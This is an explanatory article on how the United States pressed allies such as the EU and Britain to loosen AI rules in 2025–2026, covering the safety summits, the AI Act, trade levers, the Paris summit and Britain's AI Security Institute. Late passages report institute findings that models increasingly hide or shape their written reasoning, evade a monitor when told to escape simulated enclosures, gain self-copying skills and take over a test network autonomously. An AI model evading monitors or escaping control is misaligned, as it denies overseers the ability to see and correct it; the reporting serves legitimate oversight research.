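# United States pressure on allies' AI regulation and safety agendas, 2025–2026

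## Allied AI safety policy and American leverage before February 2025

From February 2025, President Donald Trump's administration pressed allied governments to loosen their rules on artificial intelligence (AI) and on American technology companies. The main targets were the European Union (EU), Britain, South Korea, Japan, Australia and Canada. American officials used speeches, refusals to sign joint statements, trade talks, tariffs and visa bans.

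The Trump administration's pressure on allies reversed the American position on AI safety. Under President Joe Biden, the United States had helped to found international work on AI safety, and when Trump took office it chaired the network of government institutes that tested advanced models. American policy on taxes aimed at large technology companies changed much less, because Biden's officials had also threatened tariffs over them. Judging what the later pressure achieved requires knowing what the allies had promised by January 2025 and how much of that was law.

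### The summits and the safety institutes

In November 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration mainly concerned "frontier" AI, roughly the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The governments saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or loss of human control, and worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to write risk-based policies at home, while accepting that national approaches might differ. The declaration was not legally binding, so a government could later change its position without breaking a treaty.

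A smaller group discussed testing on the second day. It included ten countries, the EU, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not China, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The same ten countries and the EU met again in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea co-hosted. There they agreed to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which the Australian government published. They endorsed AI safety institutes and stated an ambition to link them in an international network.

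Ministers from 27 countries and the EU gave more detail the next day. They described two kinds of severe risk. One was a model that gives non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and the other was a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign this time.

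The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the commitments that sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit. Each company would publish a framework before the French summit, setting out how it measured the risks of its frontier models and which risks it would treat as intolerable. If safeguards could not keep a model's risks below the intolerable level, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

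The institutes were to supply the technical knowledge behind all this. Britain announced the first at Bletchley, and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives it three jobs: to test advanced models, to do research on safety, and to pass information between companies, governments and researchers. Its early tests were to cover four areas:

- help that a model could give to attackers, for example in cybercrime or biology
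- effects on society, such as bias and manipulation
- the strength of a model's own safeguards
- signs that people might lose control of it

The case for a public body was that companies did most such testing themselves and outsiders could not verify the results. Only governments had the secret knowledge about weapons that some tests needed. But the institute was "not a regulator". It would not certify any model as safe, it had no say over releases, and companies shared information voluntarily. An institute like this can lose much of its usefulness if companies or partner governments stop cooperating, even if the law stays the same.

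The United States set up a counterpart at almost the same moment, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, promised that the two would work "in lockstep", in remarks that accompany the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Raimondo also launched the international network at Seoul. Italy and Germany had been possible members as signatories of the founding statement, but Kenya took the last place, as CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) recounts. (CSIS is a Washington research centre.)

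The United States chaired the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. The other members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The fact sheet for the meeting, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, describes a modest programme. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had led a joint test of one Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. Biden's officials also had a commercial motive. They hoped the network would help to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation", a complaint about foreign rules that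 continued after they left office.

### The AI Act as the EU adopted it

The EU had gone further than anyone else in the network by passing a binding law, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024) describes the law's four tiers of AI use. Most systems, such as spam filters, face no obligations under the Act. Chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with a machine. High-risk systems must meet strict requirements on data quality, risk management and human oversight. A few uses, such as "social scoring" of citizens by governments or companies, are banned.

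The high-risk tier covers many ordinary uses of AI in business and government. The annex to the Council of the EU's text covers eight areas and includes software that filters job applications, scores borrowers, monitors students for cheating in exams, assesses evidence in criminal cases or helps decide asylum claims. AI used as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices, can also count as high-risk.

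The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* sets out separate duties for makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies use to build products. Makers must document each model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Makers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, must also test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Makers that release a model as open source are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

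The Act presumes systemic risk once the computing used in training reaches 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb estimates that total as

computing ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Meta reported that the 405-billion-parameter Llama model had trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold, so the model in the network's first joint test was also one that the EU's strictest model rules were written to catch. Training at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros by the Commission's estimate. The Commission can move the figure as technology advances, and it can also designate a model below it, for example because very many people use it.

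These duties bind any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Only a handful of companies made models with systemic risk, and most were American, which gave rise to the common complaint in Washington that a European law governs American laboratories. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for banned uses and 3% for most other violations, according to EUbusiness' *European Artificial Intelligence Act*. To make compliance easier, the Act provides for a voluntary Code of Practice for model makers, which independent experts were still drafting in January 2025.

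Little of the Act applied at once. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Article 113*, reproduces the original timetable, which ran as follows.

| Date | What was to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on unacceptable uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for the high-risk uses in the annex; fines for makers of general-purpose models |
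| 2 August 2027 | High-risk rules for AI in already regulated products; deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |

The EU later moved some of these dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). When Trump took office, the Act had been adopted but none of its substantive duties applied yet, and opponents had eighteen months to try to weaken it before the main high-risk rules were due to apply.

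### AI rules, platform rules and digital taxes

American officials often complained about "digital" regulation as a whole. The phrase covers three families of rules with different purposes.

Rules on AI itself govern how companies build, test and use AI systems. The AI Act is the leading example.

The EU regulates online platforms through two laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to deal with illegal content, and those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks, such as harm to children or to elections. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the largest technology companies may use their market power. For example, a search engine covered by the DMA may not rank its owner's other services above those of rivals.

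Digital services taxes take a share of large technology companies' revenue from users in one country. Since 2019, France has charged 3% on revenue from targeted advertising and online marketplaces. The tax applies to companies that earn at least €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France from such services. These companies are mainly American. American officials call this discrimination, but French ministers answer that the tax applies to any company of that size.

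Google is subject to the EU's AI Act, the EU's platform laws (the Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act), and France's digital services tax, because it makes general-purpose models, runs a search engine and a video platform, and sells advertising in France. If the French parliament repealed the tax, Google would still have the same duty to test its models. YouTube would still have to remove illegal content if the EU dropped the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while other Commission departments enforce the platform laws against the biggest companies. The Commission cannot trade away the tax, because it belongs to France. If an ally gives up a tax because it fears tariffs, that does not show it would also give up safety testing.

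In March 2024 the European Commission used the Digital Services Act (DSA) to ask large platforms and search engines how they handled the risks of generative AI, so a demand to suspend the DSA would also have affected some oversight of AI.

### The American means of pressure

The tool closest to hand for a dispute over foreign rules is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. A case runs in five steps:

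1. A company or trade association petitions the US Trade Representative, the official in charge of trade policy, who has 45 days to decide whether to investigate. The Trade Representative can also open a case without a petition.
2. The Trade Representative asks the foreign government for consultations and invites public comment.
3. Usually within twelve months, the Trade Representative decides whether the practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce. The practice need not break any international agreement.
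4. If the answer is yes, the Trade Representative may impose tariffs, restrict foreign service companies or charge them fees, or settle with the foreign government. Measures normally start within 30 days, though the Trade Representative can delay them by up to 180.
5. The measures lapse after four years unless an American industry that benefits from them asks for their renewal.

In Trump's first term, the United States threatened France with tariffs over its digital services tax. The US Trade Representative opened a case on the tax in July 2019, found it discriminatory that December, and in July 2020 announced 25% tariffs on French goods worth about $1.3 billion a year, including cosmetics and handbags. France put off collecting the tax for most of 2020, then resumed. The United States suspended the tariffs before they took effect. Biden's Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, did much the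 same in June 2021, when she announced tariffs on six other countries with such taxes, including Britain, and immediately suspended them. The threat against France led to a delay and some negotiation, but France kept the tax.

The president can impose other tariffs without citing a complaint about digital rules. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president tax imports that the Commerce Department finds to be a threat to national security, and Trump used it in 2018 against steel and aluminium from allies. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president wide powers over foreign commerce in an emergency, though no president before 2025 had used it for tariffs. These tariffs become linked to technology policy through bargaining, when the United States raises a tariff on cars or steel for one stated reason and then offers to lower it in return for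 a concession on technology policy.

The Immigration and Nationality Act lets the secretary of state bar foreigners whose presence would, in the secretary's judgement, have serious adverse consequences for American foreign policy. Refusing a visa penalises a particular regulator or campaigner but does not change the law that person worked on.

Export controls restrict what allies can buy. The Commerce Department can require a licence for advanced AI chips, including many made abroad with American technology. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and ten EU members, could buy chips almost freely, while the other seventeen EU members, including Poland, faced limits. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, the learned numbers that make a model work.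 Trump's officials announced its withdrawal in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, but the rule had shown that Washington could give some allies less access than others. Allies also depended on the United States for AI models, though this dependence was softer. American companies made most of the leading models, and a foreign safety institute could test them before release only if the companies agreed.

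Most of these allies also rely on American forces for defence, through NATO in Europe and bilateral treaties in Asia. South Korea alone hosted about 28,500 American troops. No statute connects this protection to technology rules, but an administration can link them without one. JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice-president, raised such a link in September 2024 in a dispute over platform rules. After an EU commissioner warned Elon Musk about content on X, Vance suggested in an interview with the podcaster Shawn Ryan that American support for NATO should depend on European respect for free speech. This kind of pressure is the hardest to trace, because a government that softens a law for fear of losing protection has little reason to admit it.

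### January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Biden had signed the order on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required companies training the most powerful models, those using more than 10^26 operations, to report to the government and share their safety test results. It also directed federal agencies to develop standards and guidance. The revocation did not abolish the American safety institute, which the Commerce Department had created separately, or take the United States out of the international network.

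On 23 January, Trump signed a further order directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, undo anything that hindered American dominance in AI, and write a new action plan within 180 days. The ministers at Seoul had hoped to have their risk thresholds ready for the summit in France, which opened on 10 February.

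## The Paris summit of February 2025

France spent more than a year preparing the summit, which it named the AI Action Summit and chaired jointly with India. French officials had already moved AI safety out of the centre of the programme before delegations arrived at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 February 2025. Vice-President JD Vance spoke there the next morning. Because the programme had changed before he spoke, his speech seems to deserve only part of the credit that supporters gave it for changing the subject, most plainly in the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*.

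### The agenda before Vance spoke

Anne Bouverot, who organised the summit for President Emmanuel Macron, explained it to French members of parliament on 5 February. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025) lists five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trustworthy AI, and global governance. Safety, which had been the whole subject at Bletchley, fell mostly under "trustworthy AI". Bouverot said the summit had a clear economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI, and she hoped that people who tried the technology would fear it less. The organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* refers to "a shift from science fiction to reality". Neither remark rejected safety research, but both could be read as signs that the risk of AI escaping human control was not a priority.

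In his speech to the summit on the evening of 10 February (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025), Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI and offered investors France's nuclear electricity. He remarked that a "good friend" across the ocean might say "drill, baby, drill", but in France it was "plug, baby, plug". He also promised simplification, and his examples were mostly slow procedures, such as permits for data centres and approvals for clinical trials. His model was the rebuilding of Notre-Dame cathedral, where the state had set a deadline, streamlined the paperwork and put somebody in charge. He did not mention the AI Act, and he left "smart regulation" for the heads of government to discuss the next day.

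By the evening of 6 February, five days before Vance spoke, every EU government's delegation had voted to endorse the summit's closing declaration, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025).

### Vance's argument

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes. According to the full transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk not about AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but about AI opportunity. He argued that conferences on new technology tend to be too afraid of risk, and that governments should lean the other way with AI. Countries would win the future, he said, by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". Near the end he allowed that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but he did not say which concerns deserved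 attention.

Vance argued that AI could bring an industrial revolution on the scale of the steam engine, and that heavy rules at the start could deter people from taking the risks it would need. As evidence, he said that light rules in the United States had encouraged experiment, and that more than half of the estimated $700 billion the world would spend on AI in 2028 would probably go there. He also said that the companies asking most insistently for safety rules are very often the ones already ahead, so governments should check whether a rule serves the public or the incumbent. He supported "international regulatory regimes" that helped people to create AI, and asked Europeans in particular to be more optimistic.

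Vance named two specific laws, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). On the DSA, he accepted that governments should stop a predator from reaching a child online, but thought it "something quite different" to stop adults from reading an opinion that a government considers misinformation. He blamed the GDPR for endless compliance costs at small firms, and said some firms had simply blocked European users. He did not mention the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act or digital services taxes, but his warning was broad enough to cover all of them. He said the administration had heard that foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that "America cannot and will not accept that". He threatened no penalty and did not mention tariffs or troops.

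Vance then turned to ideological bias. American image generators had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women, and Vance took this as a sign that companies and governments were pushing social agendas through AI. He said the administration would make sure that American AI systems were free of such bias and never restricted citizens' free speech. For allies, this connected AI to the dispute over regulating online platforms. If Washington regards a rule against misinformation on social networks as censorship, it will probably object to the same rule for chatbots.

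Vance predicted that AI "will never replace human beings". He said it would make workers more productive and raise their wages, and he thought industry leaders who talked about replacing workers had missed the point. He argued that the most immediate uses of AI, in fields such as law and medicine, mostly supplement people's work. He also hoped that a well-trained American workforce would attract companies that had moved jobs abroad, which could mean other countries losing those jobs.

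Vance's last warning was that partnering with authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He spoke of cheap, subsidised cameras and 5G equipment without naming China, but the timing made the target fairly obvious. A month earlier, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released a free reasoning model, and shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia had dropped 17%, as Hallam (2025) recalls in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. Vance promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States with American chips, and that the country would be the "partner of choice" for everyone else. He was asking allies to buy American AI, regulate it lightly and avoid the Chinese alternative.

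### The case for the speech, and the objections

Vance's argument has a stronger form than he had time to give. Legislators who write AI rules early have to guess which uses will do harm. A harmful product has visible victims, while nobody notices a useful product that a rule prevented, so regulators drift towards caution. The cost of complying is also largely fixed. A company of ten people may need much the same legal advice as Google, which can afford it and may even welcome the barrier to smaller rivals. If one group of countries holds back, suppliers elsewhere fill the gap, including some that answer to authoritarian governments. On this view, governments should let people build first and legislate once real harms appear. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, calls this "permissionless innovation" and praised Vance for defending it.

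Macron answered shortly after Vance spoke. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said, according to the Oman Observer's *AI development ‘needs rules’, says Macron* (2025). In Hallam's summary, he reasoned that people will reject AI if they think it unreliable, so rules that create trust also create customers. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister and Macron's co-host, had similarly called for common standards to address risks and build trust just before Vance spoke. A defender of Vance could reply that the public had taken up chatbots in huge numbers before any of the AI Act's main duties applied. That reply is fair for chatbots but weaker for AI used in a hospital or a court, where the person being judged by the system has usually not chosen it.

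Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, responded to the complaint about costs. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she argued that the AI Act gives 450 million people a single set of safety rules "instead of 27 different national regulations". This argument holds only if many of the 27 countries would otherwise have passed their own laws. If most would not have, the Act adds costs, as Vance argued.

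His evidence from investment is weak. American companies did spend far more on AI, but they also had more capital and computing power, both of which von der Leyen said Europe lacked. The figures don't show how much of the difference was due to light rules rather than money.

Vance's argument that regulation favours incumbents has force against the AI Act's high-risk rules, because they reach many small firms, such as those that sell software for sorting job applications. It has very little force against the strictest duties for general-purpose models, which fall on a handful of large developers and spare the start-ups and graduate students he wanted to protect.

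Vance closed by comparing AI to a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. Such weapons, he said, are dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". This is probably his deepest disagreement with the Bletchley declaration. If the danger lies in who holds the technology, it makes sense to build it quickly and keep it from adversaries, as Vance proposed. The governments at Bletchley had also worried that people might lose control of advanced systems, a danger the sabre comparison leaves out. Legislating after harm occurs is reasonable when the harm is small enough to correct, but Vance did not discuss cases in which it might not be.

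### Simpler rules and European money

Von der Leyen defended the AI Act, saying that safety was in the interest of business, but she also said "we have to cut red tape. And we will." She did not say which rules she meant. The Commission announced the same week that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm from AI, but the main dates in the AI Act stayed the same for the moment.

She was more definite about money. A group of European investors and companies had pledged €150 billion, and the EU would add €50 billion to reach a target of €200 billion, under the name InvestAI. Part of the money would pay for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models. The EU had already spent €10 billion setting up twelve smaller "AI factories", which give start-ups and scientists access to public supercomputers.

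Macron also favoured cutting red tape in his closing address, though Vance had already left the summit. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Emmanuel Macron at Paris AI summit* gives his three messages as faster innovation, trust, and international governance. On simplification, the European and American leaders could sound almost alike. The headline on a report by Adamson and Madhani (2025), *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*, ends with von der Leyen's words "We have to cut red tape and we will", which a reader would naturally take for Vance's.

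Von der Leyen promised simpler rules on 11 February, the same day Vance spoke, but the message was ready before his speech and does not appear to have been a concession to him. Her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the European working meeting*, given on 10 February, covered computing and investment and did not mention simpler rules. But that evening Macron told his audience that her strategy would be a chance "to simplify our regulations". Vance said he was pleased to find a "deregulatory flavor" in many of the summit's conversations.

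France already had reservations about the AI Act when the EU was negotiating it, while Joe Biden was president and the United States was promoting safety institutes. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, told parliament in March that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself, and that France had held this position during the negotiations (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2025).

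The United States still influenced the European turn. Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI three weeks before the summit. The Oman Observer wrote that Europe had "taken note" and that leaders broadly agreed 2025 was not the year for new AI rules. In January, companies had also presented Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres, at the White House. The French newsletter cafetech, in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, interpreted Macron's €109 billion as a reply to Stargate and described the summit as a promotional operation for France. Fear of falling behind the United States pushed European leaders towards lighter rules before any American official had demanded them in Paris.

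The speech turned a European debate about competitiveness into a public American demand, made in front of the people who would have to meet it. After that, a European leader who loosened a digital rule would have trouble showing that the idea had come from Europe.

### What the declaration contained

The AI Action Summit closed with its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The statement covered only civilian uses of AI and set six priorities: wider access, open and trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, environmental sustainability, and international cooperation. It did not require signatories to change any laws or meet any deadlines.

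Nine countries, among them France, Germany, India and Kenya, launched a platform to support AI in the public interest. A related foundation, Current AI, began with €400 million, according to Chappaz's testimony. The signatories welcomed an observatory at the International Energy Agency to track AI's power use. They also planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, a more cautious approach than Vance's prediction about work. They reaffirmed two United Nations projects, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it.

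The declaration had one short paragraph on safety. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note[d]" the voluntary commitments that companies had made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to the reliability of information. They did not mention biological weapons, loss of human control, the safety institutes, or the risk thresholds that ministers at Seoul had hoped to propose by this summit. The EU had endorsed the declaration before Vance spoke, so his speech cannot have caused these omissions. American diplomats may have influenced the drafting earlier, but the hosts' own choice of themes is enough to explain the omissions.

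The first list of signatories names 57 countries, with Estonia entered twice. China, India, all 27 EU members, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea signed. The Law Gazette later gave 60 national governments and Climate Action gave 61, probably because the French presidency let countries join after the event. Every member of the international network of safety institutes signed except the United States and Britain, which had founded the first institutes. The companies on the first list include Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models, but not OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta.

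### The two refusals

The United States gave no immediate explanation for not signing the declaration, Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters, and the Law Gazette also reported that it declined to give its reasons. Vance did not mention the declaration in his speech. News reports cited his remarks on excessive regulation instead, but these fit the text badly because the declaration did not regulate anyone. The best clue is in The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025), which mentions reports that American officials had questioned the declaration's wording, reportedly including the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". Those words stayed in the declaration's title, so if Washington did ask France to remove them, France and the other signatories declined.

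Explaining why Britain did not sign the declaration, a government spokesperson told the BBC that it "agreed with much of the leader's declaration" but wanted more "practical clarity" on global governance and a better answer to "harder questions around national security". The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* also quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who found it hard to identify what in the text the government disagreed with. Britain still signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

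When reporters asked whether Britain had followed Washington, a Downing Street spokesman replied, "This isn't about the US," according to The Independent. The denial is weak evidence, since a government that had done so would probably say the same. Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister in the culture department, repeated the original explanation almost word for word in a letter that July, which shows only that the government's official explanation had not changed.

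The declaration's text is better evidence, and it partly supports the British account. The Bletchley declaration had covered cyberattacks and biotechnology, and the Paris declaration left both out, so a government that cared about security had grounds for complaint. Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits that concern with security. Britain said it refused to sign because the declaration did too little about the dangers of AI, whereas Vance had told the summit to worry less about them. The Law Gazette wrote that the two countries had refused "apparently for contrary reasons".

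But thin language on security does not usually stop a government from signing a non-binding document, especially one it mostly agrees with. Chappaz told the French parliament that Britain had also been heavily involved in the preparatory work, which makes its refusal to sign more surprising. A wish not to stand apart from Washington in the new administration's first weeks would explain the refusal well, but this is an inference from the circumstances, and the British government has consistently denied it.

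### Reactions to the outcome

American supporters liked the speech's priorities. Michael Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, called it "a much-needed paradigm shift" after two summits devoted to safety. The Free Press, an American news site, called it a very good speech. In *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, written for a conservative readership, Hodges (2025) made a point of quoting the line about safety concerns not going out of the window. Hodges also read the speech as a rebuke to large American technology companies, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with Vance's promise to defend them from foreign regulators.

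In Britain the refusal attracted more criticism than the speech did. The fact-checking charity Full Fact titled its statement *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). French officials emphasized the summit's success. Chappaz called it an immense success, but Laetitia Saint-Paul, the member of parliament who chaired the hearing, conceded that the two refusals had somewhat weakened the declaration.

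Specialists in AI ethics and specialists in catastrophic risk were both disappointed, for different reasons. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI regretted the lack of progress on common rules but welcomed the move away from the "AI safety" framing of the earlier summits. People who worked on the most capable models objected to that move. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and asked governments to treat the risks more urgently because the technology was advancing so fast. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also said the summit had missed its chance to confront the dangers of frontier models.

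## Britain's AI safety institute and its postponed AI bill

Britain had set up the first AI safety institute, and its Labour government had promised a law requiring companies to let the institute test their most powerful models. Between the Paris summit and December 2026, the institute got a new name and a narrower remit but kept testing models, and ministers repeatedly postponed the law. American pressure seems to explain rather little of what happened to the institute. It explains more of the law's delay, although until late 2026 the evidence for this came mostly from unnamed sources and politicians' guesses.

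### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to study criminal misuse of AI. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

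Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with a list of things it would no longer cover. eWeek, a technology news site, called the new focus a significant departure from the institute's 2023 aim of exploring all the risks of AI, including social harms. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. There is some support for both accounts, since the institute's first list of test areas included bias as well as security risks.

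Kyle (2025) gave a fuller explanation ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the House of Commons science committee. Other programmes in the technology department would deal with bias, including a competition for technical ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", which would include Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. Citing Bengio's international scientific report, he also wrote that danger might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain could not safely ignore this. Vance had left out the risk from the models themselves in Paris.

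The new name may have been a concession to Washington. The sentence about bias and free speech reads like an answer to Vance, who had complained about both in Paris that week. But Kyle said the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations", and no public document shows an American official asking for it. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised the change in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. It objected to what it saw as a turn towards defence and national security, where it thought advanced models carried serious risks of their own. Most likely, Britain kept the work it valued most, described it in terms the new administration could accept, and gave up a topic that ministers were willing to move elsewhere.

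### What the institute did under its new name

The institute kept its funding and staff. In 2025 its website listed funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside research on how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Alignment is central to AI safety and only loosely related to crime or national security.

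The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) pooled its tests of more than 30 models. By then, the best models completed about half of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025 on simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers without permission. The report also covered political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots, so the institute had not entirely stopped studying AI's effects on society.

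Two reports from December 2026 show how far this work had gone. The first, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, describes an attack on a simulated company network that the institute had hardened and given no deliberate way in. Both of OpenAI's models took over the network without human help in every completed run, and both did original security research to do so. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The conditions favoured the attacker, because OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Even so, no model had beaten the institute's much smaller and weakly defended test network until April.

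The second report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, is about human oversight. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs that a model is planning something it should not. The institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what the written reasoning shows when asked to. It also told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures while a second system monitored their actions but not their reasoning. Recent models evaded that monitor more often than older ones. The institute judged that no other method could yet fully replace reading the reasoning.

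The institute appears to have largely kept up its safety research after dropping "safety" from its name. Loss of human control was one of its original subjects, and it was still publishing blunt findings on it nearly two years after the name change, although the Trump administration had shown little interest in the subject. Research on bias did lose its place on the agenda, and the published work doesn't show which projects the institute decided against.

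The more serious weakness was that the institute still needed companies' consent to test their models, which the bill was supposed to change.

### The postponements

Labour had promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had already agreed to let governments evaluate their frontier models before deployment, and the bill would have made that commitment a legal duty, according to *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025). The bill would have been much narrower than the EU's AI Act, with no equivalent of its high-risk rules for hiring or credit.

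Many people expected the bill soon after the July 2024 election. In November Kyle said it would come within the next year. Shortly after the Paris summit, the government delayed it until the summer of 2025 at the earliest. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributed repeated delays to fear of a backlash from the new American administration. But a senior Labour source had also told The Guardian that there were still "no hard proposals" for what the law would look like. The government may well have been both worried about Washington's reaction and undecided about what the bill should contain.

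Jackson reported that in March Onwurah publicly warned that the delay might reflect an effort to align with the Trump camp, which vocally opposed AI regulation. Onwurah belonged to the governing party and ran the committee that scrutinised the policy, so she was well placed to guess at the government's motives, but she did not claim to have seen an American demand.

The next postponement had a mostly domestic cause. The Guardian reported in *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more ‘comprehensive’ bill* (June 2025) that the law would be delayed by at least another year because ministers wanted to add rules on copyright. Musicians, writers and publishers were then fighting the government over whether AI companies could train on their work without permission. A wider bill would settle more disputes, but it would take longer to write and more people would have reason to oppose it.

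Ministers also had an economic reason to delay the bill. In January 2025, a week before Trump took office, Prime Minister Keir Starmer published a plan to speed up the use of AI across the economy. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, argues that his government was largely counting on American investment for growth. A government in that position is likely to hesitate over a law aimed at American laboratories, even without pressure from Washington.

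### The technology deal and its suspension

Starmer secured promises of investment when Trump made a state visit in September 2025. The two governments signed a memorandum called the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covered AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. According to Kirkwood's summary, their plans for AI included joint research, more exports of models and data centres, more closely aligned policies and common technical standards. They also wanted the AI Security Institute to work more closely with its American counterpart, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal.

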